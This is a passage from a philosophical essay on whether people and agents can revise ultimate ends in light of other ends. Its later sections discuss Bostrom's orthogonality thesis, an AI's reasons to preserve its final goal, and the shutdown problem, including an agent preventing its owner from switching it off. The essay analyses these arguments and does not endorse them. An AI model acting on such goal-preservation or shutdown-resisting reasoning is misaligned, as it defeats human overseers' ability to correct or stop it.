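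Suppose, to use invented figures, that the time and worry of going over her weekend plans amount to a loss of 1 for the player. On an ordinary day she has a 1 in 20 chance of finding a better plan, which would be worth 10 more to her. The expected gain from thinking again is 0.5, which is less than the loss, so she should leave the plan alone. Then the hospital rings to say that the operation may move to another date. If the chance of finding a better plan is now 1 in 2, the expected gain is 5, and she should think again. She should also think again on an ordinary day if a better plan would be worth 100 more, because the expected gain is again 5. How often it makes sense to reconsider therefore depends on what else the agent wants and how much she wants it.

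Stability in this sense is compatible with holism, because an agent's desires can depend on her other ends even when it is not worth her while to check them, which is all that Bratman's argument concerns. On the morning before the hospital rings, the player's plan may already have lost its point, though it is reasonable for her to go on with it. Stability would conflict with holism only if settling on a plan by itself gave the agent a reason to carry it out, whatever her other ends. Bratman rejects that as bootstrapping.

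Settled plans do often gain new support, but for ordinary reasons. Raz mentions someone who has bought golf clubs and would have to spend more money to take up tennis. She has a better reason to stick to golf than she did at first, but only because changing now costs more. If a friend gave her a racket and free lessons, much of that reason would disappear. Raz also faults both people who keep changing course because the alternatives always look better and people who are too stubborn to consider alternatives. A stubborn person can pursue a sub-goal for years after it has stopped serving anything she wants.

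### Pursuing several ends over time

Bratman and his critics mostly discuss intentions an agent has at a particular moment. Sergio Tenenbaum argues in *Rational Powers in Action* (2020) that this is the wrong place to start, because most of what people aim at takes a long time and has no exact point of success. Brunero notes that Tenenbaum's theory, unlike means-end coherence, applies primarily to intentional actions rather than intentions, and covers means that are sufficient or merely helpful as well as those the agent believes to be necessary.

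A chess player wants to get better at endgames this year, and she also wants to read to her children in the evenings. No single evening of study is necessary for her chess, so means-end coherence never requires her to study on any particular evening. If she considers tonight by itself, an hour of study will make no noticeable difference, while an hour of reading will give everyone definite pleasure, so she will read to the children. She will make the same choice tomorrow for the same reason, and after 300 evenings she will have learned nothing about endgames.

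Tenenbaum argues that someone can fail to be rational over a period without failing at any moment within it. The player made no mistake on any evening she read to her children, but her choices over the year were a mistake, given that she wanted to improve and had plenty of evenings for both. He treats Quinn's well-known puzzle in a similar way. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with a dial from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one step and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between adjacent settings, so each step looks worth taking, yet if he takes them all he will end in agony and would gladly give back the money. On Tenenbaum's account, the man has two vague ends, to be richer and to live without much pain, and he has to stop somewhere even though no particular step ruins the second.

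Tenenbaum also disagrees with Bratman about plans. If the player adopts a policy of studying on Tuesdays, Bratman would say that she has a settled intention and that there are standards for when she may reconsider it. In "Reconsidering Intentions" (2018), Tenenbaum argues that such standards are either superfluous or mistaken. She does nothing wrong by skipping one Tuesday because her daughter wants another chapter, so long as she studies often enough over the year. If she skips nearly all of them, we can criticise her for failing to pursue her end without needing to add that she reconsidered her policy too readily.

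This seems right as a description of where she goes wrong, but knowing that she must study on some evenings gives her little help in deciding whether to study on a particular Tuesday. If she can always put it off until tomorrow, she may well need a fixed day, for the reasons Bratman gives. Tenenbaum can accept this and count the fixed day as one more means, worth keeping for as long as it helps.

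On either view, the player doesn't have to rank chess against her children every evening to keep the two in proportion. Each end limits the other over months, and many ways of dividing the evenings would satisfy both. Suppose that in December she finds that she studied four times. This doesn't prove that she never had the end, since people neglect things they care about. Raz suggests also looking at whether she feels conflict or remorse. If she is annoyed with herself, she probably still wants to improve but has pursued that end badly. If she only shrugs, improving at chess may no longer be one of her ends.

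## Whether ultimate ends can be revised in the light of other ends

If the player who studied only four times all year simply doesn't care, she has lost an end, but she has not necessarily revised it in the sense of question (c). She has done that only if one or more of her other ends made it reasonable to give up or change her aim of playing better chess.

It is hard to see what could justify an ultimate end. We usually justify a goal by showing what it serves. For example, a chess player buys a ticket to get to Leeds, and she plays in a tournament there to improve her chess. But an ultimate end serves no further goal, so we can't justify it this way. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1954 that reason has "nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, quotes this remark to oppose it. He agrees that we can't justify an ultimate end (he says "final end") in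 the way we justify the steps toward it, but he infers only that its justification must be of a different kind.

Philosophers have looked for this other kind of justification in how people make vague ends definite, in how well their desires cohere, in the usefulness of having ends at all, and in experience.

### Making a vague end definite

Many ultimate ends are vague. *Specification* means making a vague end more definite, as distinct from finding a means to it. Aurel Kolnai drew attention to it in "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962), as did David Wiggins in "Deliberation and Practical Reason" (1975–6), an essay on Aristotle. Wiggins pointed out that someone who wants a satisfying profession has to work out what would count as one before he can ask how to bring it about. If that profession turns out to need ten years of training, he may reconsider what would satisfy him.

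Suppose the chess player wants to play well for its own sake. Playing well could mean having a high rating or finding good moves in difficult positions, and until now she has never separated the two. She also wants to be at home at weekends, and she dislikes how irritable she becomes after losing a game that counts. A high rating would take most of her weekends and many games that count. She could instead look for good moves in a long weekly game with a strong neighbour, without a clock or a result to report. She decides that this is what playing well will mean for her. The weekly game is now what playing well consists of, rather than a means to it, and she wants it for its own sake. But her end has changed, because it no longer gives her any reason to seek a high rating.

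*The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* makes a similar point with a kind of example from Henry Richardson's work. A diner wants something light and vegetarian, sees that the salad is the only such dish, and thinks it would be rather nice. She will then want the salad for its own sake, not as a means to eating something vegetarian.

Richardson (1986), in *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, proposes a non-arbitrary way to specify ends. People should choose the specification that gives the best fit among all their ends, and a trained perception of the situation helps them recognise those ends. He argues that they can specify ultimate ends in the same way. If he is right, holism gives the player some guidance where means-end reasoning gives her none. She can decide what to aim at in chess partly by considering her children and her temper, although she does not play chess for the sake of either.

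One might object that she has only uncovered what she already wanted. Perhaps she had always cared about good moves and never much about her rating. We can test this by asking what she would have decided if her other ends had been different. If her children had grown up and she loved travelling, she might well have specified playing well as doing well in tournaments, and it is hard to say she would have been wrong about herself. If both answers were open to her, there was no hidden desire to uncover. It seems likely that both were open, because her end was so vague, though some people surely do learn from such reflection only what they had wanted all along.

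Kolnai had a more serious doubt. He held that genuinely practical reasoning is about ends, yet he called specification "shot through with arbitrariness". Millgram (1993), in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, connects this complaint with Sarah Broadie's argument that a more definite end cannot follow from a less definite one, even with facts or truths of logic added. A premise about what the end amounts to would help, but then we have to ask how anyone could know it. Richardson can answer that the agent's other ends supply what is missing. They may not settle the matter, since solving chess problems at home might fit the player's life just as well as the weekly game. But people often have several suitable means to an end too, and nobody concludes that choosing a means is not reasoning.

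Specification has a different limitation, which is that however carefully an agent specifies her end, she will not discover that she should never have had it. A player who settles on one way of playing well, and then plays that way, still achieves her original end of playing well. Schmidtz remarks that a man can wonder whether a maroon tie is right without asking whether he should wear a suit at all. The comparison is a little unfair, because a suit is already a fairly definite aim, but giving up the suit altogether requires another kind of reason.

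### Keeping the desires that hang together

Michael Smith, from whom Myers took the idea that desires respond to judgements as a system, describes how a person might drop an ultimate desire. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he compares deliberation about desires with John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust general principles and particular judgements until they support one another. A person can ask whether some more general desire would explain and justify her specific ones. Acquiring it would make her desires more unified, and Smith thinks that unity makes a set of desires more rational, as it does a set of beliefs. She may also find that an old desire does not fit the new set, and lose it.

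For example, suppose the player likes teaching her daughter chess, helping beginners at the club, and showing a neighbour's son how to read a map. She wants each of these for its own sake. It occurs to her that she cares about people coming to understand things, and she begins to want this in general. She also wants Martin, one of the beginners, to lose his games. He has never harmed her, and she gains nothing when he loses. The two desires do not contradict each other, and her preferences could include both and still be transitive. But nothing else she wants supports her desire that Martin lose, and that desire fits poorly with her wish to see beginners improve. By Smith's test, she would be more rational without it.

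This test is stronger than the consistency that Davidson's interpreter looks for. Someone with an incoherent ranking could not use consistency to decide whether to care more or less about chess, but could use unity, which favours whichever desire has more support from the others.

Smith's test favours desires that fit with an agent's other desires, even when those others are bad. The swindler who befriended the widow enjoys deceiving people, wants their money, despises them for trusting him and takes pride in his patience. He also wants his daughter's respect. Because that desire doesn't fit with the rest, his desires would be more unified if he stopped caring what she thought. Smith's test therefore seems to recommend that he lose his only decent desire.

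Smith would reply that a person's reasons depend on what everyone would want if they were fully rational, and that fully rational people would converge on the same desires. He discusses a successful criminal who thinks he has reason to gain wealth however much it harms other people. Nearly everyone disagrees, and Smith considers the criminal intellectually arrogant for sticking to his opinion when he cannot show where they go wrong. The swindler may be just as arrogant. But other people's disagreement counts against him only if he and they are trying to answer a question that has the same answer for all of them, and the unity of his own desires is no evidence that they are. Smith does not claim to have proved that people would converge, and thinks they can find out only by arguing with one another.

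It is also unclear how much unity a person's desires need. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt values what he calls thematic unity among them. Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, sees the point of having enough coherence to keep desires from defeating one another, but doubts that people need more. He describes a man who enjoys both Schubert and the blues singer John Lee Hooker, though not in the same situations, and who cares about winning at tennis and about global warming in quite different ways. These desires compete unsystematically for the man's attention, and it isn't obvious that he would be better off if they had a common theme.

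Moran seems to be right, and this affects how we should understand the player and Martin. The player's liking for chess might have no more support from her other desires than the man's liking for the blues, and nobody would think this a reason to give it up. Her desire that Martin should lose is a problem because it conflicts with something else she wants for its own sake. If she gives up that desire, she does so because of this conflict, not because her other desires fail to support it.

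### The usefulness of having an ultimate end

In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, Frankfurt (2009, first published in 1992) starts from the familiar contrast between things that are valuable because they are useful and things that people value for their own sake. He argues that having ends of the second kind is also useful, because a person who had none would have nothing meaningful to do. Schmidtz uses a similar idea to explain how someone could have reasons to adopt an ultimate end.

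In Schmidtz's main example, a teenager called Kate has no idea what she wants to do with her life, but she wants to settle on a career. He calls settling on a career a *maieutic* end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have other ends. She decides to become a surgeon, goes to medical school and comes to value surgery for its own sake. Choosing surgery was a means to settling on a career, but once she has settled on one she no longer has that aim, so she isn't pursuing surgery as a means to it.

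When Kate stops looking for a career because she has found one, her reason for being a surgeon is as good as before. If she had instead become a surgeon for the prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have lost her reason to go on.

Schmidtz rejects a possible objection that people must pursue an end for the same reason they chose it, which would imply that Kate is really still practising surgery in order to have a career. He may have cultivated his own love of writing partly because he knew it would help him get a university job, but it would be odd to conclude that he must lose interest in writing when he retires. People's attitudes to a thing often change once they have adopted it as an end, and they can foresee this when they choose.

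Some ends also serve this purpose better than others. Kate plays jazz guitar for its own sake, but her friends find her playing intolerable. She also wants to be good at what she does, an end she never chose. Schmidtz thinks the guitar cannot give her the sense of doing something important that she gets from surgery. He also thinks a worthwhile end should be neither too easy nor overwhelming. He quotes Frankfurt, who held that a life devoted to doing great good merely by pressing a button would be less meaningful than one devoted to a smaller good that required complex and varied activity.

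This lets us criticise an ultimate end even when the person who has it is content. Schmidtz describes a chess grandmaster who finds chess supremely important partly because he is losing his capacity to find anything else important. He may be as satisfied as he could be, but he may also have less to live for than if he had chosen differently. Schmidtz adds that we should be cautious about such judgements, and that forcing the grandmaster to give up chess would not necessarily benefit him.

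However, usefulness may be the wrong kind of reason for caring about something. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that people who love gardening live longer. This gives him a reason to make himself love gardening, but it doesn't show him anything in gardening to love. If he values gardening only because it is good for his health, he doesn't yet love it.

Schmidtz can accept much of this. He says that people rarely acquire an ultimate end by a simple act of will, but grow into it, as they grow into loving a particular person after wanting someone to love. The widower can spend his mornings in the garden because of what the doctor said, and in time he may care about the dahlias for their own sake. But the doctor's advice would have supported any other absorbing hobby equally well. Schmidtz writes that he aims to show how ultimate ends can be rational *as choices*, not as ends. Showing this doesn't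 answer someone who already loves gardening and wonders whether it deserves so much of her life.

Frankfurt would not expect her to find a reason that settles this. As Moran explains, Frankfurt thinks that caring about something is not a response to its value, and that people have reasons because they care about things. He also thinks that the question of what to care about is inescapably circular, since nobody can say what would make one life better than another without already having views about what matters. Moran answers that scientific inquiry also has to start from beliefs and standards the inquirer already holds, and that this would beg the question only if the inquirer could not correct them later. The gardener has to begin with what she cares about now, but she might revise it later.

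### Learning what matters from experience

Scientists correct many of their beliefs through observation, and Millgram thinks that practical reasoning has something similar. An acquaintance of his called Michelle looked after plants in offices. She found a tree that had lost almost all its leaves and tried to save it, because replacing it would have been expensive. She pruned it, watered it and treated the roots, and the tree recovered. She was thrilled, discovered that she liked the challenge of bringing living things back to health, and decided that her next job would involve caring for them. Pursuing a sub-goal, keeping costs down, had led her to a new ultimate end.

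Millgram argues that her pleasure was *evidence* that the work was worth doing. Someone who looks in the refrigerator and sees milk does not infer its presence from other beliefs. Observations like this keep theoretical reasoning from merely rearranging arbitrary beliefs. In Millgram's view, pleasure is a judgement of the same basic kind, namely that what one is now experiencing is desirable. Like eyesight, it can be mistaken, as the drug addict's pleasure is.

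A Humean, or anyone who thinks that people seek only pleasure, will say that Michelle wanted pleasure all along and learned that trees are a way to get it. Millgram replies that this misdescribes what she wants, which is to look after trees. Inquiry tends to leave people with firmer convictions, but they inquire because they want to know what is true. If they were after conviction itself, they could get it by listening to persuasive people. Similarly, people use pleasure to find out what is worth having, and once they believe that a pleasure is no guide to this, it tends to feel hollow.

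Millgram also appeals to experience to answer Broadie. He imagines wondering whether Mummenschanz, a mime company whose members imitate inanimate objects, would make for an entertaining evening. A friend's description does not settle the question, but he can buy a ticket and find out. What he learns is the kind of premise that Broadie thought nobody could supply.

But to learn from a pleasure, one must be able to tell a reliable pleasure from a misleading one, and this seems to require a standard that one did not learn from pleasure. Millgram can reply that observation has the same problem. Nobody can compare her beliefs with the world directly, so she checks one observation against others. Michelle can do the same by trying another tree, or noticing whether she still wants to go to work in February. The analogy is less exact when other people are involved. If two people disagree about whether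 there is milk in the refrigerator, at least one is wrong, but if Michelle's sister finds trees tedious, perhaps neither sister is wrong. Millgram explains this by saying that different things are desirable for different people. That is surely true, but it means that Michelle has fewer ways to discover that she is wrong.

In practice she will often have to rely partly on her other ends to judge how far to trust her experience. If she enjoys her new work but neglects her friends because of it, and comes to regret this, she has grounds for doubting her first enthusiasm. Experience can still give someone a reason, independent of her other ends, to revise an ultimate end.

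### Williams on deliberation from existing motives

Bernard Williams allowed for a great deal of revision but denied that anyone has reasons independent of her motives. In "Internal and External Reasons", included in *Moral Luck* (1981), he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach a motive for doing it by sound deliberation from the motives she already has. He called these motives her *subjective motivational set*, which includes desires in the ordinary sense as well as ways of evaluating things, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties and projects.

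Williams did not think that every desire gives its owner a reason. A man who wants a gin and tonic, and mistakes the petrol in front of him for gin, has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. Williams also thought that deliberation involves much more than finding means to an end. It includes fitting several projects together in time, deciding which of two conflicting things matters more, and working out what would make an entertaining evening. He gave imagination an important role too. Someone may lose a desire when she vividly pictures satisfying it, or acquire a new one when she pictures something that had never attracted her.

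Suppose the chess player has always wanted to play professionally for its own sake. She then imagines an ordinary week of that life, with a hotel room in a strange town and nobody to talk to after the game, and finds that she doesn't want it at all. She may have learned no new fact, and nobody has shown her that professional chess is bad. She sees this end differently because of her attachment to other people, which was already part of her motivational set. This is the kind of revision at issue in question (c), and it needs no reason from outside her motives.

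Williams illustrated a limit of his account with Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were all soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. Williams held that if no sound deliberation from Owen's own motives would lead him to enlist, he has no reason to enlist. Similarly, if the bear cares nothing for his neighbour, we could call him cruel, but on Williams's view he might have no reason to spare the neighbour's life.

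Most proposals about ultimate ends fit within this account. Richardson and Schmidtz both begin with ends the agent already has. Smith accepts a version of Williams's view but believes deliberation would bring everyone to the same desires, whereas Williams thought people with different motives could deliberate perfectly and still have different reasons.

Millgram's case is harder to classify. Before Michelle saved the tree, she could not have worked out from her existing motives that she should spend her life among plants. Williams could say that she was already disposed to enjoy such work and that this disposition belonged to her motivational set, so she learned something about herself. Millgram would say she learned that the work was desirable. But he allows that it might be desirable for her and not for her sister, so the two descriptions are closer than they sound. They have different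 implications if someone enjoys a thing that isn't worth enjoying. Millgram can say that this person's pleasure is mistaken, while Williams would have to find the mistake in her other motives or her beliefs.

### Circular support and mutual support

Hurley holds that if someone has good evidence, drawn from other desirable ends, that an object is undesirable, she will stop wanting it. This is plausible for sub-goals, but whether it holds for ultimate ends depends on what the other ends are evidence of. Kate wants to do things well, and her friends have given her good evidence that she will never play the guitar well. She might reasonably decide to play less, or only when she is alone. Neither decision implies that playing isn't worth wanting, and she may well still want to play.

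The evidence counts against the desire itself only if it bears on what she sees as good in its object. Suppose a man hunts deer for its own sake. Asked what is good about hunting, he says that it brings him close to wild animals. This is what Anscombe calls a desirability characterisation, and it need not name a further result that he hopes for. He loves watching birds, also for its own sake. Over the years he notices that he feels closest to a bird when it is going about its life without noticing him. He begins to think that a man who shoots a deer is not close to it in any way he cares about. Something he values in birdwatching has given him a reason to doubt hunting, though both are ultimate ends for him.

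This suggests a way around the original obstacle. An ultimate end serves no further end, but people can usually say what is good about it, and what they say can be mistaken in the light of other things they value. A Humean will suspect that closeness to animals was the real end and hunting only a means, in which case the example belongs under question (a). But if hunting had been only a means, the man should have been willing to swap his rifle for binoculars once he found that they brought him closer to animals. If he was unwilling because he thought of the hunt itself as a kind of closeness, then he has changed his mind about the end, not about how to reach it. In real life the two cases may be hard to tell apart.

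Even if the hunter accepts every step of the argument, he may still want to hunt. Amit (2018), in *Rational Desire and Organic Holism of Justification*, begins from the fact that people often pursue ends they no longer value, such as old hobbies or friendships that have become lifeless routines. Hurley's claim is therefore too strong as a prediction about ultimate ends, but it still holds as a claim about what would be reasonable, at least where one end bears on what a person sees as good in another.

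Amit goes further than Hurley and holds that the ends people value are justified by the other ends they value. He credits this view to conversations with Anselm Müller, whose work deals with holism in Aristotle's ethics. But if the hunter's love of birds can count for or against his hunting, and vice versa, the justification may seem circular.

Schmidtz accepts that a person's will to survive and her ultimate ends can support each other in a circle. She begins with an instinct to survive, but bare survival cannot hold her interest for long, so she finds things to live for by adopting ultimate ends such as surgery. These ends strengthen her will to live, and survival then matters to her in a new way, because it enables her to be a surgeon. Schmidtz argues that this circle is not vicious because its links are factual claims about human psychology. He compares the original instinct to a launching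 pad, which a rocket leaves behind, rather than to the foundations on which a building continues to rest.

The links may well hold, but they could hold equally for the swindler. His schemes give him something to live for, and he needs to stay alive to carry them out. The circle explains how his ends sustain one another, but it doesn't show that any of them is worth having.

Support between ends is *circular*, in the objectionable sense, if each end gets all its justification from the others. It is *mutual* if each has some justification of its own, which the others can strengthen or weaken. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis explained the corresponding point about beliefs with the example of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Suppose two witnesses answer a yes-or-no question, each is right six times out of ten, and we start with no view about the answer. If they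 agree, the probability that they are right is

(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 0.69

and a third witness who agrees raises it to about 0.77. If the witnesses are only guessing, the probability stays at 0.5 however many of them agree. And if each is right only four times out of ten, the agreement of two lowers it to about 0.31.

If we treat desires as evidence of what is good, we can see why unity among them helps in some cases and not in others. The hunter's love of birds and his doubts about shooting support each other because each has some claim to be right on its own. The swindler's desires agree very well, but if they are worse than chance as a guide to what is worth having, their agreement gives us even less reason to trust them. The desires must also be independent of each other. A man who learned from his father to value toughness, hard work and contempt for weakness may find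 that these values support one another, but because they come from the same source, they in effect count as one piece of evidence.

The comparison requires desires to have some initial credibility, and philosophers differ over where it could come from. Hurley would look for it in the judgement that each desire contains, Myers in the normative beliefs that desires follow, and Millgram in the pleasure people take in what they do. Schmidtz says that unchosen ends have a certain inertia, in that people need reasons to reject them but not to keep them, which makes them a starting point but not evidence of anything. A Humean cannot treat desires as evidence, because he thinks desires cannot be right or wrong. He can agree that the hunter would be more at ease if he gave up shooting, and that this is a good reason to give it up for someone who wants to be at ease, but he would not say that the hunter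 had been wrong about hunting.

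## An agent with a single fixed ultimate end

The hunter could doubt hunting because he also loved birds. Someone with only one ultimate end has no second end to set against it. All her sub-goals serve that end, and it is hard to see what could lead her to revise the end itself. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent could be fully intelligent, and about whether her end would be as fixed as it seems.

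### The man who counts blades of grass

The American political philosopher John Rawls discussed people of this kind in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called an end *dominant* if a person subordinates all her other aims to it. When two of those aims conflict, she need only ask which does more for the dominant end. She does not have to weigh them against each other, a task for which Davidson and Kenny had no rule. One of Rawls's examples is Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, who thought that people should prefer health to sickness, or wealth to poverty, only so far as this helps them serve God.

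Rawls conceded that pursuing a single ultimate end doesn't necessarily break any principle of rational choice, but he thought it would strike most of us as irrational, or more likely as mad. Loyola's end sounds less alarming than some others partly because it is so vague. The fanaticism is plain if we replace it with money or political power.

Elsewhere in the book, Rawls imagines an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. We would probably look for a hidden explanation, such as a wish to avoid other people. But if he really can enjoy nothing else, and nothing will change him, Rawls accepts that a life arranged around counting is good for him.

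The mathematics is a sub-goal, and the man would drop it if someone offered to support him. Still, he isn't a pure example of an agent with one end. He presumably dislikes cold and hunger, so on a freezing morning he has some reason to stay indoors that has nothing to do with grass. He also enjoys counting, so he can answer Anscombe's question about what he sees in it.

### Bostrom's final goals

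In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines artificial agents that need not enjoy anything. Such an agent's only fundamental goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the digits of pi for ever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal (his term for an ultimate end) could be. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning.

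The Humean theory of motivation would support this thesis. If the theory is correct, an agent could learn everything, including what is good, without acquiring a new goal. But Bostrom does not rely on the theory. He argues that even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming them. It might even be so alien that it had nothing we could recognise as beliefs and desires. It would then be doubtful whether the agent *wanted* paperclips at all, and the dispute over pro-attitudes would not apply to it.

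Davidson held that a creature must have many desires to have one, but he did not require it to have many ultimate ends. An agent that ultimately cares only about paperclips could therefore meet his requirement, since it would also want ore, electricity and a working factory, and these desires could compete for the same lorries.

Bostrom's agent can revise its sub-goals in the way described in question (a), and Bostrom expects it to do so routinely as it learns more. If it mines ore to make wire and then finds that scrap metal is cheaper, it will close the mine. Conflicts of the kind in question (b) can also arise, but only between sub-goals. If the mine and the factory need the same electricity, the agent will divide it in whatever way yields the most paperclips. For this agent, nothing competes with paperclips the way the chess player's children compete with chess for her weekends. The answer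 to question (c) is no, because the agent has no other ultimate end that could give it a reason to revise its goal of making paperclips.

A second ultimate end would change this. Writers who expect artificial agents to protect their own existence often argue that this would help with almost any goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that an agent may have a set of final goals, and that what helps with one goal need not help with the set. For example, an agent might want to make paperclips and want its owner to be able to switch it off. Preventing its owner from switching it off could help with the first goal but would defeat the second, much as the 2.30 train got Kenny's traveller to London but stopped him working on the way.

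Bostrom also argues that an agent has a reason to protect its final goal, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if it still has that goal later. Sharadin points out that such arguments depend on what it is to promote a goal. Bostrom writes of raising the chances that the agent will realise its goal. This fits the goal of counting the sand on Boracay, which an agent could finish, better than the goal of making as many paperclips as possible.

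Bostrom allows that an agent might sometimes deliberately change its final goal. It might do so because others won't deal with it unless it visibly adopts keeping its promises as a final goal, because it would gain something by adopting goals that others prefer, or because part of a complicated goal matters so rarely that storing it takes more resources than it is worth. In these cases, giving up or changing the goal serves that same goal. In Bostrom's remaining case, an agent has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. It could revise its other final goals in the light of that one, which is the kind of revision question (c) is about, but only because it has more than one final goal.

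### Working out what the end is

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that anyone could fix a complex final goal from the start. Even "maximise paperclips" doesn't settle whether staples count, or clips so flimsy that they would snap at once, or clips 20 nanometres long, which couldn't hold anything we would call paper. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, an agent that destroyed all the world's paper would defeat its own purpose. A programmer could settle some of these questions in advance but not all, so the agent would have to learn what its goal was.

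An agent can easily learn a sub-goal by keeping it if it helps with a further goal and trying another if it doesn't. Learning an ultimate end is harder to explain. If the agent changes the end for a reason, it must have found that the end fell short of some standard, and that standard then seems to have been its real end. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary. Petersen calls this *Hume's dilemma*. He answers it with specification, in which the agent chooses the version of its end that makes its goals and beliefs most coherent. He thinks coherence is definite enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

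His main illustration is an artificial agent design that Bostrom discusses, based on work by Daniel Dewey. The agent considers many possible ways of scoring outcomes and weights each by the probability that it is the right one. To use invented figures, suppose it can make either 1,000 tiny clips or 100 ordinary ones, and let *p* be the probability it gives to tiny clips counting as paperclips. The expected score is 1,000*p* for the tiny clips and 100 for the ordinary ones, so it should make tiny clips only if *p* exceeds 0.1. If it then comes to think that tiny clips almost certainly don't count, it will switch to ordinary ones, because its beliefs about its end affect what it tries to make.

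But the agent also needs a criterion for which scores are likely to be right. Petersen admits that this criterion pushes most of the problem back a step. It also seems vulnerable to Hume's dilemma, since a critic can say that the agent's fixed end was to satisfy the criterion, and that it was only finding out how. Coherence avoids this objection but settles much less, because an agent could coherently either count tiny clips as paperclips or refuse to. The chess player could use her children and her temper to decide what playing well would mean for her, but an agent with one ultimate end has no others to consult.

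Petersen's argument also has little force for simple ends such as calculating the digits of pi, which leaves far less to specify than making paperclips does. He notes Allan Gibbard's objection that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering, and argues that coherence would lead to ethical conduct only if combined with certain beliefs that he expects any superintelligent agent to have.

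One step in that argument concerns coherence over time. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any he will feel on a Tuesday. Bostrom replies that this man may be irrational in some sense but could still be excellent at means-end reasoning. Petersen disagrees, using Sharon Street's version of the case, in which a character called Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plan. Petersen concludes that Hortense in effect changes her final goals twice a week, which makes her a bad planner by Bostrom's own standards. This seems right about Hortense, but an agent that wants paperclips every day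 of the week has no such conflict between its goals at different times.

### Whether intelligence includes reasoning about ends

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. They reject it for *general* intelligence, the broader kind that people have, because that kind seems to include the ability to reflect on goals. Someone raised to count grains of sand could ask herself whether it was worth doing, and stop.

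Müller and Cannon consider four ways to resist this conclusion. Perhaps intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, or can but would not, or would reflect but never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the revised goals. They reply to all four that people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

But this evidence comes from agents with many ends. Müller and Cannon observe that people often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another and they have to decide which matters more. The woman who counts sand presumably also gets lonely and tired. Her case shows that an intelligent agent can revise one of its ends in the light of others, but not that an agent with only one end could revise it.

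Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its final goal and sometimes would, but he thinks it would hardly ever revise that goal. Suppose the paperclip agent wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a criterion for comparing the two goals, and because it has not yet changed its goal, that criterion is still the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has.

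Häggström describes one exception. A paperclip-maximizing agent meets a more powerful agent, which threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer obeys, the other agent will make and maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximizer works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its own ultimate goal solely for the sake of the original one.

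The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the agent could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips by some more fundamental measure. Häggström answered that in that case its goal had never been just to maximise paperclips, but to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This is the first half of Hume's dilemma again. If any change of goal for an independent reason shows that the agent had a different goal to begin with, then Häggström's view is protected, but only because it is true by definition that agents never revise their final goals for such reasons. The definition doesn't help us identify which agents have final goals in this sense, and Häggström himself thinks it an open question whether people do.

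His argument also depends on what the agent means by "better". Müller and Cannon ask why an agent built to win at the board game Go could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but could not think that killing everyone would have negative utility. Häggström replies that it could consider the second thought but would rightly reject it, because to an agent that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept a falsehood, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

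This does not follow, because an agent can understand words in a sense that does not depend on its own goals. Häggström goes on to consider such meanings, including one on which negative utility is a loss of pleasure, or an increase in suffering, across all sentient beings. The Go player could agree that killing everyone would have negative utility in that sense. If the Humean theory of motivation is correct, agreeing would not motivate it to act unless it also had a suitable desire. Whether it would acquire one depends on what desires are. On Myers's view, desires as a whole aim to get reasons right, so the belief that a life of nothing but Go was worthless ought to weaken the agent's desire to win. If the agent's single end were only a disposition to win, it could hold the same belief and keep playing.

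### Giving up one's only end

Bostrom and Häggström both think that an agent with one end would have good reason to keep it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that means-end reasoning requires the agent to keep it. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing ends for reasons. Bostrom's claims concern only means-rationality, but Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent that abandons its goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

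*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* gives the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she considers whether to keep this goal and drops it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. She didn't fail at her goal on Monday, because there was no cake, or on Tuesday, because she no longer had the goal. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Southan explains that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and so usually rational. The paper's claim is only that means-rationality doesn't forbid dropping a goal.

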